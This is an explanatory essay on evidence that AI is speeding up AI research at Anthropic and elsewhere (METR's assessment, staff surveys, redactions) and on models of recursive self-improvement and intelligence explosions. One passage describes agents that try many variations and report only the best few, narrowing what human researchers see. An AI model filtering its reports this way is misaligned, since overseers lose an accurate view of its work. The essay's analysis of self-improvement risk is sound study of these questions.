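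That speed-up describes how much faster researchers work. Research itself speeds up less, because it also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher on AI risk, in which the pace of research grows with the 0.55th power of researchers' speed. If researchers work 2.5 times as fast on the same compute, research then moves only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

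### What researchers say about their own productivity

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders about their use of AI. It tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build, in a few minutes, an interactive dashboard that would have taken her two days by hand. She has in one sense saved two days, but she would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may be worth very little. Kwa says that respondents reported gains of about twofold on average.

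Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI quadrupled their output, according to Kwa. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for the Mythos 5 model a few months earlier.

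The October numbers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave them very little weight because people had answered with little effort and because a company speeds up less than the individual people in it. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on another staff survey, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. The polls probably reflect a real and large increase in AI help over the year, but the number 12 itself means little.

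### Research that AI systems lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research by how much of the work Claude does. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make these ratings, so the result depends on whether Claude can distinguish leading the work from helping with it.

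Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be hard to translate into progress. If a researcher does ten experiments a month and an agent takes over two of them, its share is 20% and she has more time for the rest. But she may keep doing all ten and have the agent run three small ones that she wouldn't have bothered with otherwise. The agent's share is then 23%, but she has no more time than before.

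Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, but Anthropic's staff presumably started with the tasks Claude did best.

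OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Since that figure counts only successes, agents must have finished fewer than half of all these tasks successfully and without help, though agents that need help can still be very useful.

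*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

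Two papers are a tiny sample, and both companies have released stronger models since. The authors may also have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions their own way. But agents in the NanoGPT speedrun also combined sound engineering with a poor final result, mostly adjusting existing settings. This suggests that agents become able to complete a project before they can do it well enough for anyone to build on the result.

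### Choosing what to work on

There is least evidence for AI systems deciding what to work on. When OpenAI announced its research intern, it added that people still set its research priorities. In April, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from its Mythos Preview model was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Both companies know their own work better than outsiders do, and neither has an obvious reason to play down its models.

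The boundary is less clear than these statements suggest, because an agent that leads a week's work makes many choices, such as which results to treat as suspicious and whether to spend the remaining compute on a larger model or on repeating the last run. None of these choices sets the company's direction, but together they can determine which ideas people hear about. If an agent tries 50 variations and reports the best two, the researcher who then sets the priority is choosing between only those two.

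Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him and reports that, under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule suggests that Anthropic's newest models make a real difference to its research, though Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows the rule.

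### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The company figures so far describe who does the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the work had sped up. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

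Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and its own analyses. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, but it was analysing figures that Anthropic had collected.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. If progress is steady, the scores of Anthropic's models plotted by date lie close to a straight line. METR compared the line's slope before October 2025 with its slope afterwards.

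The later line was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the models' scores rose about as much in one year as they would have in nearly two at the earlier rate.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because METR also had to choose how to fit the lines. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The date chosen for the bend can matter a great deal. When Anthropic tried two dates on its own data earlier in 2026, the slope rose 1.9-fold with a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and more than fourfold with a bend at Opus 4.6, which had only a short stretch of data after it. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

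METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and hadn't released. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 that left out recent internal models. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

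The choice of benchmarks may also matter. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, but could get no clear explanation of the difference. AI companies work hard on coding because it is useful in their own research and because a computer can check the result. If coding progressed unusually fast, Anthropic's index would overstate general progress. METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up, for reasons including the index's emphasis on checkable tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. But METR also points out that the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities.

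### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR didn't think these factors could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

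On the simplest reading of that percentage, AI contributed 80% of the increase in pace. The pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share was 0.72, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old rate. AI therefore raised the pace from 1.18 to 1.9 times the old rate, a factor of 1.6. That is a large effect, but smaller than the doubling in most headlines. It is close to the factor of 1.7 that follows from Kwa's estimate for the spring, though both figures are so uncertain that the match may be luck.

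Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research "primarily via AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions", although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Their account is consistent with the 26% in Anthropic's index, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The index therefore doesn't measure the share of progress that Claude achieves alone.

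The evidence for the 80% is mostly secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say only that something was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it would like, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

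Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check but said the details would amount to a roadmap. That reason is plausible, but it doesn't make the 80% easier to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

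### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by considerably more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a two-step argument to try to estimate how much. She took no part in her colleagues' assessment and didn't see the full version.

Suppose extra training compute and better methods each contribute half of normal progress, and only the search for methods speeds up. To double the overall rate of progress, researchers must find methods three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods contribute two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

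Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight, much as Kwa did with coding and other work, so to find methods 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10 times, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and need more and more help to keep up a faster pace. It would be as though each researcher at Anthropic had ten days to work for every day that passed.

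Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. But the agreement is weak support, because METR gives the polls so little weight and squaring the result magnifies any error in it. The calculated gain also depends on how much research relies on compute. Under Greenblatt's estimate, which Kwa used, researchers need to be only 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. So two people who accept METR's measurement can disagree almost threefold about how much AI now helps the average researcher.

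Kwa's estimate of 2.5 was for help with coding in the spring, and Cotra's is for all kinds of help in October, so both could be right. That would mean AI's help had grown about fourfold in half a year or spread well beyond code. Anthropic's data on how its researchers now spend their time could show which happened, but the company hasn't published it.

### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of speed-up. As Cotra describes the version from July 2026, the company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the reason. (Economists and forecasters also discuss a threshold beyond which progress would keep speeding up by itself, which is a different one.)

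Anthropic said in a risk report published in August that AI had sped up its research a great deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. A fuller version, shown to METR but not made public, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

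METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, and said the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

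Anthropic changed its position five days after METR published. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the second is partly a forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

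### Has the pace kept rising?

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that progress hadn't kept accelerating. He read the results on OpenAI's tests with real research tasks as flat, for example. METR's assessment appeared two months later and drew on models Naam couldn't have known about. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before, but that the unreleased models rule out this conclusion.

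That makes it hard to argue that nothing has sped up at Anthropic. But METR's main figure compares one year with the period before it, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 28 in the past year. They could have risen by 14 points in each half of the year, or by 10 in the first half and 18 in the second. The average for the year would be the same, but only in the second case would the pace still have been rising when the year ended.

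METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. It found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress within the next year. However, its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it isn't confident that it found them all.

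## Whether better successors would set off an intelligence explosion

Even if machines kept getting better at improving AI, progress could slow down, because the remaining improvements might become harder to find faster than the machines got better at finding them. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs a reason to think this won't happen.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

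I. J. Good's argument of 1965 takes only a few lines, which Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, so the machine, as a better designer, could design an even better one.
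4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on down the line.
5. Each improvement makes the next at least as easy to reach.
6. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Ord points out that Good only implied the repetition in step 4. Step 5 is a hidden premise, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true. "Easy" means easy for the machine that has to find the next improvement. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as steps 1 to 4 require, but none is ever much more than 20% better than the original. If each successor is 10% better and takes the same amount of time to produce, growth is exponential but its rate stays the same. For progress to speed up, each improvement has to make the next one easier.

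In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version. He used "AI" for human-level machines, "AI+" for machines beyond the human level and "AI++" for machines as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", which covers wars, disasters and decisions not to build such machines. To support the third step, he assumed that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. This assumption makes explicit part of a premise Good left unstated, and Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns might defeat it. Later critics, such as David Thorstad in 2024, have concentrated on this assumption, according to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and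 Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

It is also unclear what "10% better" means for intelligence. Ord cites chess programs, which have improved at a fairly steady rate on the usual Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI progress is speeding up therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

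### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that people solve problems with the help of their bodies, tools, books and colleagues, so intelligence can't be increased inside a brain separately from everything else. A gifted child who grew up alone in a forest, for example, would invent very little. He also argued that no human brain has designed a better one. Civilisation as a whole has extended what people can do, and Chollet expected AI to progress in the same way.

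He added that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science produces better instruments and computers, which scientists use to do more science. Yet in his view scientific progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Whenever one part improves, another holds the system back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have replied that brains matter as well as surroundings. Chimpanzees with access to our libraries and laboratories wouldn't do science. AI models are also trained on much of what civilisation has written down, so they are unlike a person who grows up alone in a forest.

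Another reply is that science lacks the feedback Good's argument depends on, in which better researchers produce still better researchers. A better microscope doesn't give the next generation of scientists better brains, and training another scientist takes more than twenty years. A better AI model, however, can do some of the research itself, in as many copies as the available chips can run. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that AI research is free of bottlenecks. Chollet's essay gives good reasons to look for them but little evidence about how much they would slow progress.

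### When progress would speed up by itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) restate the hidden premise as a condition that companies could in principle measure. The condition uses *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

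The output here is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and the input is the level of efficiency that researchers have already reached. A higher level affects the speed along two paths. Directly, it can make further gains harder, because researchers have used up the easy ones, or easier, because old methods help them find new ones. Efficiency also acts through the models: better methods produce more capable models from the same chips, and those models help to find further methods. Elasticities multiply along a path, and the paths then add up:

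total = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on further gains).

Say the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up further gains by 0.6%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If models became three times as useful to research, the last number would be 1.8 and the total 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

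Progress speeds up by itself if the total is above 1. To see why, call the total *E*. After efficiency has doubled, gains arrive 2ᴱ times as fast, but the next doubling needs a gain twice as large, just as going from 2 to 4 is twice the distance from 1 to 2. Therefore

length of the next doubling = length of the last × 2¹⁻ᴱ.

At a total of 0.6, each doubling takes about 1.32 times as long as the one before. At 1.2, it takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

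| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.32 years | 12 years | 47 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 3½ months | 5.8 years |

At 1.2, the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. In the model, an endless series of doublings therefore takes only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The result means that something outside the model must intervene before the 7.7 years are up.

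Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth without limit in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The model produces both if the total stays above 1 forever, but only a period of acceleration if the total falls below 1 after a while.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

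To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much each extra point has to raise research productivity. They rely on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so each further doubling of efficiency in the same time has required twice the effort. They also use an estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to keep up its pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research productivity, which is about 15% per point.

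Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually adds 9% to output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI had quadrupled their output. Sixteen successive gains of 9% give a factor of four. Since 9% is below the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

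Both numbers are shaky. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates differ widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. Repeating the calculation with other estimates that the paper cites, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7% |
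| 3 times | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 1.5 times | 42% |

With the highest growth estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already exceed the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher.

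The 9% is based on staff opinions, which probably overstate the gain. It also counts only people's work, although research needs compute too. With Thomas Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold speed-up, the figure would be about 6%. Another limitation is that the calculation combines Opus 4.8's score with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity rose by only 20% in total over the first eight points and the rest of the gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

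In September, Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, less than a doubling would be enough. Naam stressed that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

### What a doubled pace shows

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

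But a doubled pace doesn't show whether the total elasticity is above or below 1. Suppose that efficiency used to double every year, that a new generation of models has just helped it double in six months, and that the company adds no more people or chips. If the total is 0.6, the next three doublings take about 8, 10 and 14 months, so the pace soon falls below its old level. If the total is 1.2, they take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4 months. In practice, companies keep adding people and chips, so progress may not slow even if the total is below 1.

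In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev's equivalent is the extra research productivity an improvement brings, divided by how much harder it makes the next improvement. If this number is above 1, gains multiply from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. A company that spends enough can make rapid progress even with a number below 1, while one whose number has just passed 1 may at first seem to be making ordinary progress.

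The acceleration could also be a *growth spurt*. If AI is good at improving only some of the processes that training needs, it can't save more than those processes' share of the compute, just as speeding up Gemini's kernel could never save more than 5% of the training time. Progress then slows until someone improves the other processes.

Several months of rising growth rates would not be enough either. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but still be finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues would rather have companies publish data on the loop, especially how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

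### Ideas get harder to find

The oldest doubt about Good's hidden premise is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured this across several industries. They found that doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past progress on further progress is well below 1.

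Even so, the chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Components per chip doubled about twenty times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times, so each generation needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Chip progress didn't explode because faster chips didn't produce more engineers. If a chip twice as fast had meant twice as much research, progress would easily have become a runaway loop. Ord describes a simple model of this kind, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If AI systems did the research and the first doubling of their speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and the series would end in an explosion after four years.

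AI models can supply research labour, but AI software seems to have less room than chips for ideas to get harder to find. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of research effort has produced only about one doubling of software efficiency, compared with nearly five for chips. Researchers have also used up some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text, which they can do only once. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the cost of a 1% improvement rose about twelvefold.

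In Burtsev's model, increasing difficulty could end an explosion that had already begun. The reproduction number might stay above 1 for some time and then fall below it as improvements to the current approach to AI ran out. A new approach might then raise it again.

### Compute for experiments

A million tireless researchers at an AI company would still have to test their ideas. If researchers and experimental compute are strong *complements*, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments. Experiments already take a large share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

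In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far computing power and human researchers can replace each other in AI research, using the way AI companies respond to changes in price. If companies switch from people to computing power when it gets cheaper relative to salaries, each can partly replace the other. If companies keep the two in the same proportion, they probably need both. The results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues (who include both Whitfill and Wu), and depend heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

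The usual reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small test model, researchers can run twice as many tests on the same chips. This works only if small tests reliably predict how large models will behave. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains so far have been larger in large training runs. In the extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, better methods would eventually stop helping unless the company kept buying chips.

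Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why that finding may not apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If AI researchers couldn't get more chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories do now. Nobody has tested how much progress they would make this way. A simple first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

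### Retraining time

A better training method doesn't help with research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord uses the term *generation time* for how long one round of improvement takes. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but designing a better first stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

Most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, which makes it too easy to derive infinite growth. Ord proves that if generations have a minimum length, growth can't become infinite by any particular date, however large each improvement is. Only a finite number of generations fit into the time, and each adds a finite amount. For growth to become infinite by some date, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero, and fairly quickly.

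This matters less in practice than in the mathematics. If, in the example with a total elasticity of 1.2, each doubling required a new generation of models that took at least three months, doublings would speed up until the eleventh, after about six years, and then come every three months. Efficiency would not become infinite after 7.7 years, but it would be growing sixteenfold a year.

Burtsev derives a similar limit in a different way. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, even a company with unlimited staff and chips can multiply its extra gains by at most 1.5 every six months. To go faster, it has to shorten the cycle or raise the reproduction number.

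Companies can shorten the cycle by improving parts of the system that don't require full retraining, such as the tools around a model or the later rounds of training. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on one coding test this way without changing its underlying model. But Ord expects these shorter cycles to stop producing gains quickly unless the model improves too. He suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

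### Tasks that only people can do

An AI system that instantly does 90% of a research project may leave people with months of work on the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model built around this problem. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, objects to earlier models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

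Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. (Efficiency here concerns running the models, though it is related to algorithmic efficiency in training.) An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI labour soon becomes plentiful for some tasks, but people still have to do the others, which slows the research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

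The tasks left to people limit research capacity, and the limit depends on how well extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. With the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise capacity at most about sixfold, and on nine-tenths of the tasks, about 370-fold. Because the limit rises so much as AI takes on more tasks, an explosion is possible in the model even though people always keep some.

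Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. If longer tasks are rarer in a regular way, each doubling cuts the number of tasks that only people can do by the same proportion.

He then asks how many times each kind of progress doubles when the total research done so far doubles. An explosion needs both answers to be above 1:

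| Kind of progress | Doublings per doubling of research | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates meet their conditions, though the efficiency estimate only just does. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He concludes that better measurement of efficiency would do more to settle the question than all the other data combined.

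Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, either of which could stop an intelligence explosion, so the 49% is not the chance that one will happen. METR's tasks also have clear goals, whereas the work that people keep longest may be choosing what to investigate. If Klainerman is right that new concepts will have to come from people, AI systems will still need people for that work even if their time horizons grow. An AI system could complete well-defined tasks of any length and still, as Ord notes, lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples.

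### Hardware, data and real-world testing

Live Science's article on AI that builds itself also includes a researcher named Bentley, whose concerns are hardware and real-world testing. Software that improves itself still runs on existing chips, which a company can use more efficiently, but only up to their top speed. Making more chips takes factories and electricity, and making better ones usually takes years of development.

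Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so together they could pass the threshold even if software alone fell short. If the software loop contributed 0.7 and the economic loops 0.4, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1. Robots that built factories and more robots could strengthen the economic loops further.

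But economic loops are slower, and they depend on people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say that spending on AI could reach the limits of what the economy can afford before AI makes the economy much larger.

Real-world testing is hardest to speed up when the physical process being tested is slow. If a robot's elbow takes a year to wear out, a wear test takes a year however fast the designer thinks.

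Training data raises a similar problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can make its own practice material for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. Companies also build virtual environments in which a model can practise a task a very large number of times. Optimists expect AI researchers to use such material to develop models that learn as efficiently as people do and so need little real-world data. That would remove most of the bottleneck, but it depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

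If they don't, progress could accelerate in a narrow range of subjects. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every subject, because a loop that improves AI research needs only the abilities that AI research uses. Long-standing problems in mathematics might be solved one after another while work that is harder to check improved slowly.

### What AI researchers expect

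Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

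Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce any number of ideas. One doctoral student said even experts can't recognise a field-changing idea in advance. If that is right, training an AI to recognise one will be difficult.

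Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments fail. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks looking like a crackpot.

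The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are also over a year old. At the time, one participant thought AI might need another five doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. By April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic was reporting that on some optimisation problems, Mythos Preview beat researchers who had up to 40 hours. Leading models still did poorly on complex debugging, so this was only part of what the participant had in mind.

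### Several companies and a possible end

Most of these models treat AI research as a single loop, but companies also learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. Burtsev shows that an explosion could happen even if no company could produce one alone. Suppose that at each of two similar companies, an improvement leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Gains would die away within either company alone, but the two effects add up to 1.1, so gains across both companies keep growing. Measurements at Anthropic alone could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

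Ord sketches how such an acceleration might unfold. At first, progress is exponential and people set its pace. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally it levels off, because improvements run out.

He doesn't assume an intelligence explosion would level off at the highest possible intelligence. The best possible neural network might fall far short of some other kind of system, and silicon chips might fall far short of what physics allows. Progress might also stop earlier if the systems that began it had weaknesses they couldn't detect or repair. An explosion could therefore produce systems far more intelligent than people and still end well below the highest possible intelligence, and explosions with different starting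 points might end at different levels.
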